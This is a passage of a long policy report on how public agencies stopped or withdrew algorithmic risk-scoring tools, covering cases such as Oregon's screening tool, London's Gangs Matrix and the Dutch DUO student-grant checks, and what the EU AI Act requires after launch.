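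The best reason to stop the tool was how the department used its scores. Private agencies that supported families at home could not refuse a case, even one rated 99%. According to the inspector general, a high rating brought them no extra money, and after the first month their contract paid for only one visit a month. A better formula would not have changed those terms. The contract for the tool was also an embarrassment. Walker's predecessor, who had resigned amid controversy, had awarded it without competitive bidding, according to The Chronicle of Social Change.

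### Oregon: stopped over another tool's bias?

Oregon modelled its Safety at Screening Tool on Allegheny County's and introduced it in December 2018. On 19 May 2022 the agency's deputy director told staff by email that, after "extensive analysis", they would stop using it at the end of June. The stated aim was to reduce disparities in which families the state investigated. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, report that a spokesman would not say what disparities had influenced the decision.

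Twenty days before the email, the Associated Press article *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) described research on Allegheny's tool. Between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool's scores would have put 32.5% of Black children in the "mandatory" investigation category, compared with 20.8% of white children. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon, then asked his state's officials about racial bias. Johnson and colleagues treat Oregon as an example of press coverage quickly ending a tool's use.

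The press probably affected the timing more than the decision. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Oregon Child Abuse Hotline Annual Report 2024* (2024) dates the state's work on a replacement, a structured set of screening questions, to 2020. The spokesman said the old score couldn't be used with the new process. But the new process didn't begin until August 2022, so if staff did stop using the score at the end of June, they had neither for at least a month. An agency following its original timetable would more likely have switched directly from one to the other.

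The press evidence was also about a different tool. Oregon's tool used only the state's own child-welfare records, and its developers had tried to correct for bias by setting different thresholds for different racial and ethnic groups to make the error rates more equal. In a 2019 technical report, Oregon DHS tested this correction on past cases with the model that predicted removal from home.

| Group | False positives before | False positives after | False negatives before | False negatives after |
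|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| Native American (coded "NV") | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |

(The report doesn't spell out its group codes, so "Native American" is the likely meaning of "NV".)

The correction made the error rates more similar and lowered overall accuracy only from 81% to 79%. But the corrected tool would also wrongly rate more Black children as high-risk, while missing fewer who were later removed from home. Whether that is fairer depends on which error matters more. Equal error rates are also a different goal from equal investigation rates, which seem closer to what the deputy director meant in the email. Without figures from live use, outsiders can't tell whether the tool failed by either standard.

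It is also unclear whether the replacement is fairer. The Oregon Child Abuse Hotline reported that staff sent about half of reports for investigation in 2023, a slightly smaller share than before, but this figure does not measure racial disparity. The 2024 annual report still described a fall in racial disparity as something the state expected.

### Los Angeles: eight years without a result

The Los Angeles police began using LASER and PredPol in 2011. PredPol forecast where crimes would happen. LASER also identified crime hotspots, and it ranked "chronic offenders" using points for factors such as gang membership and contacts with police.

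Campaigners had criticised both programmes for years. In July 2018 the ACLU of Southern California and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition spoke at a public meeting of the civilian Police Commission, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The following month the police chief, Michel Moore, suspended the chronic-offender programme. The inspector general's review, which is often credited with ending the programme, came out seven months after the suspension.

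The inspector general found that officers had used the programmes inconsistently and sometimes kept poor records, MyNewsLA reported. The data were too weak to show whether the programmes had affected crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. In April 2019 Moore ended the offender programme in a five-page memo. He told the commissioners in the memo that the department would not use programmes that failed to produce results, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program* (2019).

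Moore's reason for ending the programme went further than the evidence. The inspector general had found only that nobody could tell whether it worked. That still justified ending it, because a police force that singles people out for extra attention should be able to show some benefit. But the same reasoning applied to PredPol, which Moore kept for another year despite the lack of evidence. When he dropped it in April 2020, he said the pandemic had left the department short of money.

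### SyRI: a court that could not look inside

SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch authorities combine records on benefits, taxes, housing and other matters to identify people in a chosen area who might be committing fraud. Civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued the government. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

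The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, even from the judges, so the court could not check how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated. The court found that the law had too few safeguards to make up for this secrecy. It did not establish that any score was wrong. Johnson and colleagues write that the court stopped an algorithm that had falsely accused thousands of low-income residents, but they seem to be confusing SyRI with the tax authority's childcare benefits scandal.

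The government kept details of SyRI secret so that fraudsters could not anticipate it, and so it had little evidence to offer in its own defence. It might have had little to offer anyway, since the newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2019 that SyRI had not led to the discovery of any new fraud. If the ministry had counted the cases SyRI found, it could have ended the system years earlier, without a lawsuit. But that would have been a narrower outcome, because the court's objections applied to the whole law and would have held even if SyRI had caught many fraudsters.

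### Amsterdam's careful failure

Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating these mistakes. Its Smart Check model was meant to choose which new welfare applications an investigator should look at more closely, a choice caseworkers had been making. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They also chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to the score. The city later gave several versions of the model to reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, who published their investigation in 2025.

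An early version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, even though nationality was not an input. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more heavily. The example below uses invented numbers and a standard version of the method.

| Past investigations | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrant background, error found | 500 | 0.80 | 400 |
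| Migrant background, no error | 500 | 1.20 | 600 |
| Other applicants, error found | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| Other applicants, no error | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |

Before the change, investigators had found errors in 50% of the first group's cases and 30% of the second's. Afterwards both groups appear to have a rate of 40%, so the model is less likely to use other inputs as a substitute for migrant background. In Amsterdam's tests on past cases, the method largely removed the difference.

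The city then tried Smart Check on real applications for three months in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the project late that year.

The reversal may have happened because the weights came from people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants in general. A correction that suits the first group can overshoot in the second. Chance may also have contributed. If a pilot flags 100 people in each of two groups, and each flag has a 60% chance of being wrong, the observed shares of wrong flags could easily differ by up to 14 percentage points. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 740 flagged people in each group.

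On a favourable reading, Amsterdam's safeguards worked. The city tested the model on a small scale, measured what it had promised to measure, and stopped when the results were poor. Illinois and Los Angeles had used their tools for years without being able to say whether they worked. The German state of Baden-Württemberg did much the same as Amsterdam with PRECOBS, a predictive policing system. Redden and colleagues report that the state invited an independent review of its trial, which informed the decision not to go ahead.

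Another reading is that Amsterdam shouldn't have started the project, which took several years and cost roughly €500,000. Before the pilot, a council representing welfare clients had sharply criticised the project, partly because it treated applicants as suspects. Reweighting could not answer that objection. When the project ended, caseworkers went back to choosing cases themselves, with any biases they had before.

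The first reading is more convincing as a judgement on the pilot, because tests on old cases had suggested that the bias was fixed and only live use showed otherwise. The model also did no better than caseworkers, which was enough reason to stop whether or not the new bias was real. The second reading is more convincing as a criticism of the years of development. The city could have asked much sooner how much better than caseworkers the model would have to be, and whether welfare clients would accept it even if it were that good. California asked such questions earlier. It spent $195,273 developing a child-welfare model and dropped it without putting it into use.

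### A stop rule written before launch

A stop rule is a written commitment, made before launch, to withdraw a tool if a particular result occurs. Without one, officials have to decide what counts as failure after they have spent the money and trained the staff, when it is tempting to accept whatever result they get.

Oregon came fairly close to setting a rule for when to stop its child welfare screening tool. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief* listed outcomes that the state expected by December 2019, including fewer investigations of low-risk reports and less racial disproportion among children placed in care. But the list had no figures and named nobody who would act if the outcomes didn't appear. The state had also just merged its local hotlines and hired about 70% of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare, and the brief said it might be difficult to identify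 the effect of any one change.

Suppose that caseworkers at a welfare office currently find an overpayment in 30% of the claims they choose to investigate. A usable rule might be that the tool is worth its cost only if at least 40% of the claims it flags contain an overpayment.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Share of flagged claims in which an investigator finds an overpayment of more than €500 |
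| Safeguard | Investigators don't know whether the tool, a caseworker or a random draw picked the claim |
| Sample | The first 200 flagged claims with a completed investigation |
| Limit | Stop if fewer than 70 of the 200 (35%) have an overpayment |
| Deadline | Nine months after launch; stop if the 200 results are not in |
| Who counts | The city's internal auditor |
| Who decides | The director of benefits, by name, within five working days |
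| Restart | Only as a new version, with a new test |

The limit of 70 is halfway between the counts expected at the two rates, and the sample size determines how often chance will lead to the wrong decision. If the tool's true rate is 40%, the expected count is 80, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 6.9. The count would still fall below 70 about 6% of the time, causing the office to drop a good tool. If the true rate is only 30%, the expected count is 60, and the tool would pass by chance about 7% of the time.

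With a sample of 50 and the same 35% limit, each mistake would happen more than one time in five. So the office also shouldn't apply the limit after the first 50 claims, because stopping whenever an early count looks bad will throw away many good tools. If it wants an early check, it should set a lower limit for that check in advance.

Without the deadline, missing data would keep the tool running. When the Dutch ministry had trouble getting outcome data for its youth tool, the old version stayed in use for years. The deadline would make a delay count against the tool, so people who want to keep it would have a reason to get the data.

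Some faults can be found without a sample of cases. If the software gives a reference case the wrong score, the rule should require an immediate pause until someone has fixed the fault and repeated the test. This rule would have taken OxRec out of use seven months sooner. Bias needs a separate limit and usually a larger sample, as Amsterdam's pilot suggests.

The main objection to a fixed rule is that it may remove a mediocre tool that is still better than the alternative. The example addresses this by comparing the tool with caseworkers instead of requiring an ideal level of accuracy. Circumstances can also change unexpectedly, so the director should be able to overrule the result, but only by publishing the count and a signed explanation the same day. Moore could have kept PredPol under such a rule, but only by publishing his reasons.

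The rule also has to specify how staff will work once the tool is switched off. The Dutch probation service had not yet decided this when inspectors warned it about OxRec. Johnson and colleagues recommend that agencies prepare and budget for a back-up plan. In the welfare office, caseworkers could keep choosing a share of the cases throughout the trial, which would also supply the 30% that the tool has to beat.

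## What is left to do once a tool is switched off?

Withdrawing a tool prevents new scores, but the old ones remain in case files, in other agencies' databases and in decisions that still affect people. Retiring a tool includes dealing with these, but Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm already in use did not reconsider the decisions they had made with it. Compensation was also rare, and could reach only a few of those affected. Under a court settlement, Arkansas's human services department had to pay $460,000 to three people whose benefits it had cut severely because of an algorithm, while hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing.

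### Seven jobs, with deletion last

| Step | What the agency has to settle |
|---|---|
| Replace the score | How staff will decide from now on |
| Tell staff and partners | Who received scores, and what they should do with them |
| Find the copies | Exports, emails, local lists, backups, contractors' systems |
| Decide what to keep | Which records redress needs, who holds them and until when |
| Identify the people affected | Whom the agency scored, what it then did, and how to reach them |
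| Review past decisions | Whether to reverse them all or examine each one |
| Publish an account | What went wrong, how many people it affected and what has changed |

An agency first needs a replacement for the tool, because staff will have cases to decide the next morning. The lack of a replacement helped delay the OxRec pause. The agency should decide early what to delete but delete it last, because it can't identify people or review decisions without the records.

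This order is mostly common sense applied to a few cases. Johnson and colleagues recorded what owners did after abandoning a system, but did not test whether one way of retiring a tool leaves people better off than another.

### The algorithmic imprint

Ehsan and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic imprint" in a study of Britain's 2020 A-level grades. As Johnson and colleagues summarise it, an algorithm that has been removed can still affect people through the infrastructure, working practices and social norms it leaves behind.

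A-levels are school-leaving exams that largely decide university places in England, and pupils in many other countries also take them. When the exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades. After protests in several countries, exam boards withdrew the algorithm's results and used teachers' assessments instead. According to *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023), the algorithm ultimately had no effect on the grades students received.

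Withdrawing Ofqual's algorithm largely undid its effect on grades, although pupils in England could keep the algorithm's grade if it was higher. But the replacement grades were teachers' assessments that schools had produced for Ofqual to adjust, and universities had already begun allocating places using the withdrawn grades. Even so, this algorithm was easy to retire, because the decisions were only days old and every pupil had a substitute grade ready. Withdrawing a score that several agencies have used for ten years leaves many more effects to deal with.

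### London's Gangs Matrix and its copies

The Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots in London. It listed people officers believed to be in gangs, scored them on violence, weapons and police intelligence, and graded each one red, amber or green. Every local police command had its own version, and the force shared the information with partners such as councils, schools and probation services.

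In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Met was breaching the Data Protection Act 1998. SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018) reproduces parts of the enforcement notice. The Met had given the unredacted Matrix to various public and private bodies, and officers routinely sent the data unencrypted. It had set no retention period. In some boroughs, after someone came off the Matrix, officers kept that person's details on an informal list of "gang associates" on a personal drive. Some officers also presumed that anyone who had been the victim of more than one gang-related crime had gang ties.

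Taking a person off the Matrix did not remove them from copies of the data held by other agencies. Ffrench and Whitfield (2024) write in *Escaping the Matrix* that some agencies that received the data built their own databases. They quote an Amnesty International report about a family threatened with eviction unless their son left his gang, although he had been dead for more than a year.

The Met's Gangs Matrix shrank by 31% to 2,676 people in the year after a review for the Mayor of London. The ICO said it was satisfied that the Met had complied with its notice, according to the BBC's *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. But in 2022, with a court case approaching, the Met removed more than 1,100 others, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. If so many people didn't belong on the list, the earlier clean-up had removed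 far too few.

The Met settled the case that November. It conceded that the Matrix had breached the right to private life but did not admit racial discrimination. It also had to tell partner agencies which people it had removed from the Matrix, four years after the ICO had described the uncontrolled sharing. Notifying partners is not enough, because a landlord who has opened a file on a family also has to correct it. Nobody seems to have published how many partners corrected their files.

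The Met stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024. Ffrench and Whitfield, who write from the claimants' side, say it first planned to delete the data within three months. After objections, it kept the data for a year, solely to answer people who asked whether they had been listed. It did not keep the data longer because the police no longer had any policing purpose for it, according to the Home Office's *Gangs* (2025), a minister's answer to parliament. The Home Office later confirmed that the Met deleted the data on 13 February 2025.

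### Does the replacement repeat the old design?

The Met now uses the Violence Harm Assessment (VHA), which its web page describes as "not a replacement for previous tools" that focused on gangs. But the Met announced in *Met to use Violence Harm Assessment to identify most harmful individuals* that it would use the VHA "instead of" the Matrix. The announcement's description is more natural, since both tools score people to help police decide whom to target over violence.

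| | Gangs Matrix | Violence Harm Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is listed | People police believed were in a gang | People whose recorded violence scores high enough, in a gang or not |
| Old records | No retention period when the ICO investigated | A crime report's score falls by a third every 12 months |
| Sharing | Many outside agencies | None outside the Met |
| Telling the person | "Neither confirm nor deny" until the 2022 settlement | Case by case, but in most cases no |
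| Share who are Black | About 79% | 62% by officers' observation, 45% by self-description |

The falling scores are an improvement, because people drop off the list without having to persuade anyone. A crime report worth 90 points counts for 60 after a year and 40 after two. The Metropolitan Police's *Violence Harm Assessment figures* (2026) show 1,632 people on the list on 3 July 2026. In the previous four months 770 people had joined and 710 had left, so up to 45% of those listed in March had gone by July. Many more than 1,632 Londoners must therefore have been listed at some point, and the Met will need some record of them if it has to retire this tool too.

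The figures on race are harder to interpret. In early 2024, 942 of the 1,413 people on the VHA (67%) were Black, according to a Metropolitan Police reply to an information request. The 2026 figure of 62% is the most comparable, because many people don't state their ethnicity or describe it as mixed. The Matrix's 79% may be based on another measure. Liberty's *HARMS OF GANGS MATRIX SET TO BE REPEATED, GROUPS WARN* (2024) predicted that the new tool would repeat the old discrimination, but the percentages alone can't show whether it has, because they also depend on who commits violence and whom the police record.

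The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime has already used a better test. In October 2022 it compared everyone on the Matrix with the people police had recorded as offenders and victims. It found that young Black men were over-represented and could not rule out ethnicity as a cause. The office is supposed to review the VHA every year and could repeat the comparison then.

On the evidence so far, the Met has fixed the problems with data sharing and outdated records, but it still keeps secret who is listed. By early 2024, local commands had asked for five people to be removed from the Violence Harm Assessment (VHA), and all five were. But people who don't know they are listed can't ask an officer to correct a mistake, and the Met will not give courts information about who is on the VHA.

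### How DUO's discrimination came to light

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, has gone much further in correcting past decisions. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, currently by about €2,300 a year, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 DUO gave each student with the larger grant a risk score based on three inputs, with higher scores for students who were younger, in vocational education or living close to their parents. Staff then worked down the list of scores to choose whom to visit, and an outside firm sent inspectors to the address.

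In June 2023 journalists reported that students with a migration background were being checked far more often than other students. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that 97% of the students in court cases had a migration background, though people who go to court are a skewed sample. The minister stopped the risk-based selection at once and commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate.

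PwC could not get data on students' own backgrounds in time, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. It concluded that DUO had probably checked students from neighbourhoods with a high share more often than their risk profile justified. In the education ministry's response, *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), the minister accepted that this was indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without good reason. A rule based on distance from the parental home is one example, because adult children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents on average.

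Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, later obtained data on students' backgrounds from the national statistics office. The score rated students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff then selected them for a home visit six times as often. Algorithm Audit found no sign of deliberate bias by individual officials, and the instructions staff followed, such as skipping student houses, may explain part of the gap. Switching off only the score would have left the selection by staff in place.

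DUO could have discovered much of this sooner. It had made random checks in 2014 and 2017, and when researchers later analysed them, they found that age and type of education were poor predictors of misuse. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and for students in higher education.

### Ten thousand reversals

In November 2024 the government decided to cancel every fine and repayment demand resulting from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), courts would probably exclude what the inspectors found at students' homes because DUO had chosen the students in a discriminatory way. DUO usually had no other evidence, and nobody can now establish where a student was sleeping in 2015. A court had just reasoned this way in one case, and about 80 more were pending.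 The minister chose to reverse the closed cases as well, without waiting for students to ask.

In the *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026), the minister accepts that the state is also liable for damages and sets out three groups.

| Group | Size | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Home visit, no penalty | About 12,000 | €500 |
| Home visit and penalty | About 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment, on top of the money back |
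| Visited in trials, 2009 to 2012 | Up to 4,000, of whom about 1,000 may have lost money | The same amounts, if they come forward |

DUO has good records of the first two groups. It can't trace the third reliably, so in the oldest cases it relies on former students noticing an announcement on its website. Even in the main group, contact details are sometimes missing or out of date. The minister's personal apology in 2024 went to only about 5,000 students, those whose data the government could still use.

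The first few dozen students shared €200,000 in early 2025, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025). DUO began the main series of reversals that September, starting with the simplest files. It planned to start paying damages after the summer of 2026 and to finish in 2030. The government has budgeted €61 million for the reversals and €80 million for the damages. About €54 million of the combined €141 million, or 38%, is for running the operation.

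Some of the money will go to students who cheated. Boomsma (2026) objected to this in parliament in *Motie van het lid Boomsma*. The objection is fair, particularly about the €2,000, which goes beyond undoing an unlawful decision. But to exclude the cheats, DUO would have to rely on the same tainted evidence or ask everyone to prove where they lived up to 14 years ago. Reversing decisions in bulk, as Australia did when it repaid Robodebt's debts, at least spares honest people that burden. The scheme is weaker in having DUO itself assess the claims, although some students doubt it can be objective. The government has set aside €4 million for independent legal help.

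DUO has replaced the score with random checks, which the ministry considers fair but inefficient. In a trial, DUO asked randomly chosen students to send proof of address, such as a tenancy contract, and most of these checks could be done without a home visit. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026) also describes work on a new risk model, which is short of clean, reliable data. The random checks made since 2023 would be a much better basis for the model than the old files, which have selective labels.

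### Delete the profile or keep the evidence?

There are strong reasons to delete an unlawful profile quickly. While the data exists, someone can leak it, copy it or start using it again, and the Met's informal lists show that this is a practical danger. People wrongly labelled as gang members also have good reason to want the label gone.

But the same record may be their only proof. Ffrench and Whitfield write that the Met never notified thousands of the people on the Matrix. To find out whether it had lost them a flat or a college place, they first had to suspect that they were listed, then ask before the deadline. If DUO had followed the Met's timetable and destroyed its files a year after switching off its score, the files would have been destroyed in June 2024, five months before the government decided to refund everyone.

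A sealed archive could serve both purposes. The agency deletes the profiles from its working systems and has its partners do the same, then moves one copy to a custodian outside the team that used the tool, such as a public archive or an independent trustee. For each person, the copy needs to contain only:

- their identity and the dates they were listed
- the score, its inputs and the version of the tool
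- who received the information
- what each agency did as a result, if known

The custodian opens a record only for an access request, a review of a decision or an approved audit, and logs every use. Police could not use the archive for investigations, and developers could not train new models on it. People who have seen their own record could choose to have it deleted early.

The Met's year of restricted access was a limited version of this, but the Met held the data itself, and the year ran whether or not anyone had been told. It would be better to delete the data a fixed period after the agency has tried to contact everyone and closed the last claim. A relative might open the letter, so it could invite the person to call without mentioning the gang database. In a few cases, even a private answer could expose an informant. The Met's settlement allows it to withhold information for that reason,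 with a right of complaint to the ICO.

An archive would still be a target for hackers, and it's uncertain how many people would use it. There is little evidence on either point, because few agencies have tried to contact everyone they scored.

Records also matter for the last step, the published account. The Metropolitan Police still credits the Matrix with saving lives, citing about 7,000 people whose offending rose before they were listed and fell sharply afterwards. But police tend to list people when their offending is at its worst, so it would probably have fallen anyway, and some may have offended less because they were in prison. A fair test would compare them with similar people who were never listed. Unless someone kept a research copy, the Met destroyed the data for that test in February 2025.

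## What do current laws require after launch, and would they have caught these failures?

In most of the cases so far, the agency decided for itself whether to test its tool, how long to keep its logs and whom to tell about a fault. Newer rules leave agencies less choice, but as of December 2026, most of the EU AI Act's duties for risk tools have not taken effect, the main American rules bind only federal agencies, and Britain's disclosure standard isn't a law.

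Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required agencies to assess the risks to people before they start this kind of profiling, but *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* found no such assessment for OxRec or the three sex-offence tools. The probation service has since commissioned one for OxRec, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid. An assessment in 2018 might have raised the problem of the neighbourhood score, but it would probably have missed the swapped formulas, because the assessment doesn't require anyone to recalculate a score.

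### The AI Act's new dates

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the uses that count, such as assessing whether a person will reoffend or deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The list doesn't mention child protection, so a European version of Allegheny's tool might not be subject to these duties.

The Act divides the duties between the deployer and the "provider", the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The Dutch probation service would probably be both, since it runs its own software version of Oxford's formula.

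Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them six days before that date. According to its recitals, the technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that will supervise and certify the systems. Based on the official text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the new dates for risk tools are as follows.

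| Duty | Who has it | Article | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the tool, keep logs, suspend it if it presents a risk | Deployer | 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Public deployer | 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| Register the tool and its use | Provider and public deployer | 49 | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Monitor performance after sale | Provider | 72 | 2 August 2026, on paper |
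| Report serious incidents | Provider | 73 | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The last three duties have technically taken effect, because the amendment postponed only part of the Act. But they apply to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is in the postponed part, so the duties seem unenforceable before December 2027.

Tools already in use have longer to comply. If a public authority's tool is in service before 2 December 2027, its provider and deployer have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly after the 2027 date. The amendment left that deadline unchanged but moved the cut-off from August 2026 to December 2027, so agencies have 16 more months to launch a tool and still qualify for the 2030 deadline. If the Dutch service brought OxRec back in January 2027 and used it as often as before, officers would produce more than 150,000 scores before the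 deadline.

The exception for design changes could also discourage retraining. An agency that retrains an ageing model in 2028 may have to comply with the whole Act at once instead of waiting until 2030. The Act doesn't define a "significant" design change precisely, so a cautious lawyer might advise against retraining, even though the inspectorate wants the probation service to retrain regularly.

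One part of the Act already applies to every tool, old or new. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The inspectorate thinks OxRec avoids the ban because an officer makes the final assessment using other information as well. That makes the officer's independence legally important, but the training undermined it. In a training podcast, officers heard that their own judgement was about as reliable as a coin toss. The software also displayed OxRec's result immediately before prompting officers for their final assessment.

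### What deployers will have to do

Under Article 26, a deployer must monitor a high-risk tool according to the provider's instructions and have people with the necessary training and authority oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the tool puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must, "without undue delay", inform the provider and the supervisory authority and suspend the tool, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

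This would have put more pressure on the Dutch service than the inspectorate's advice did. The service could have argued that its seven-month delay was not "undue" because officers first needed new working arrangements, but it would have had to argue this to an authority that could impose a penalty.

A deployer must suspend use only once it suspects a problem. Until then, finding one depends on monitoring, which Article 26 requires the deployer to carry out according to the provider's instructions. An organisation that is both provider and deployer writes those instructions for itself. If the instructions required staff only to check that the system was running and the fields were filled in, OxRec would have passed every year.

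Deployers must keep the tool's automatic logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. Six months is too short for most risk tools. If an officer scores someone in January 2028, an agency that keeps logs only for the minimum period could delete that log in July 2028, but a two-year prediction can't be checked until January 2030. A sensible supervisor would read "appropriate" as two years plus the time needed for an analysis, though an agency eager to save storage or protect privacy may choose the minimum.

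Public bodies must complete the rights assessment in Article 27 before first using the tool. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the assessment covers how and how often the agency will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. The agency must send the results to the supervisory authority and update the assessment if it thinks any of these elements has changed. The list doesn't include an accuracy figure or a test of the software, so an agency could describe the possible harm from a wrong score well without finding out whether its scores are wrong.

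Agencies often can't check a tool for ethnic bias because they don't hold data on ethnicity, as happened when PwC first examined the Dutch student-grant checks. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendments, lets deployers use sensitive data to test for bias if they strictly need it, keep it secure and delete it afterwards. It doesn't require them to run such tests.

### What providers will have to do

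Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, data quality, documentation and human oversight. For most risk tools, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

After launch, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, according to *Article 72*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. This is the strongest monitoring duty in the Act because it applies even if nobody complains. The details are still missing. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026, but the amended version calls for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

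The European Commission's *Recital 155* page explains that providers' monitoring should not cover the "sensitive operational data" of law enforcement bodies. This exception is reasonable for the details of a live investigation, but if a police force treats every score and outcome as sensitive, an outside vendor will have no data to check its tool against.

Incident reporting starts once a harm is known. A "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to someone's health and a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a probable link to the system, and no later than 15 days after either the provider or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on these reports in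 September 2025, a month after the legal deadline for the final version.

Under these rules, OxRec's provider might never have reported the wrong scores. If, as the government says, nobody can establish whether those scores changed any officer's advice, the provider could say it had found no probable link to a harm. The Dutch student finance agency would have had a much harder time arguing this, because its score determined whom inspectors visited.

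After a serious incident, Article 73 bars the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause until it has told the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. This requirement would help in almost any investigation, because programmers who discover a fault naturally want to fix it at once. OxRec's inspectors could date its faults to 2018 only because the version-control records had survived.

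Finally, the provider must register the system in an EU database, and a public authority that uses the system must register that use. Under a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, any "substantial modification" should be registered too. Anyone will be able to read the entries for welfare tools. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, entries for law enforcement, migration and border control contain fewer details and go into a closed section. The inspectorate classes OxRec as a law enforcement tool, so its EU entry would be closed to a defence lawyer, who would learn more from the voluntary Dutch register.

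### When is a formula an AI system?

These duties apply only if the tool is an "AI system", which the Act defines as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions. Such a system "may" also adapt after it goes into use.

The probation service told the inspectorate that OxRec wasn't AI because it doesn't keep learning. This is the weakest argument in the dispute, because the word "may" in the definition of AI makes adaptation optional. Most machine-learning systems in use don't adapt either. They are trained once and then applied unchanged to new cases.

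The meaning of "infers" is harder to settle. The inspectorate reasoned that OxRec's developers gave a computer the Swedish prisoners' records, labelled with whether and when each had reoffended, and that the computer worked out the weights from these, which is supervised machine learning. STATIC-99R, one of the service's three sex-offence tools, adds up points from ten questions. The inspectorate decided that people had devised those rules, so STATIC-99R doesn't infer anything and the Act doesn't apply to it.

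Bijlsma and colleagues, who include specialists in criminal law, AI and forensic psychiatry, examined both conclusions in *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a Dutch law journal, in July 2026. They found the case for including OxRec plausible but not settled. One argument against including it is that OxRec's developers chose the inputs and structure in advance, and the computer only estimated the weights. A neural network can also detect that, say, young people with many convictions form a distinct group. But a naive Bayes spam filter also only estimates numbers within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call that machine learning. Whether a method gets that label seems to depend partly on which university department is using it. A better distinction is that classical statistics is used to explain and machine learning is used to predict, and OxRec is used to predict.

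They were less convinced by the inspectorate's treatment of STATIC-99R. The Act excludes systems based only on rules that people have written, but this seems to be meant for tools such as a database filter that lists last month's customers. STATIC-99R's points come from statistical research. According to the inspectorate's own appendix, the tool's developers looked for the factors most closely associated with sexual reoffending and gave each a fixed number of points. If rounding the weights to whole numbers takes a tool outside the Act, other developers may be tempted to do the same.

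The European Commission favours a broad reading in its guidelines, but these aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice will make the final decision. Bijlsma and colleagues argue that a broad reading could turn the Act into a law on statistics that covers exam predictions, credit scores and heart-disease calculators, while a narrow one would leave out tools that affect people's liberty, in a field the Act names as high-risk. They don't choose between the two. The Dutch ministry told parliament in February 2026 that the service was still examining which of its algorithms the Act covers.

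The dispute matters because the excluded tools need monitoring just as much. STATIC-99R has been validated in the Netherlands, but on data from 1995 to 2002. The two tools used alongside it, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, have no known Dutch validation. Officers' final judgements matched the combined result of the three tools in 82% of cases, compared with 78% for OxRec. A Dutch agency would do better to consider how a score can affect a person than how its developers set the weights.

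### The American rules stop at the federal government

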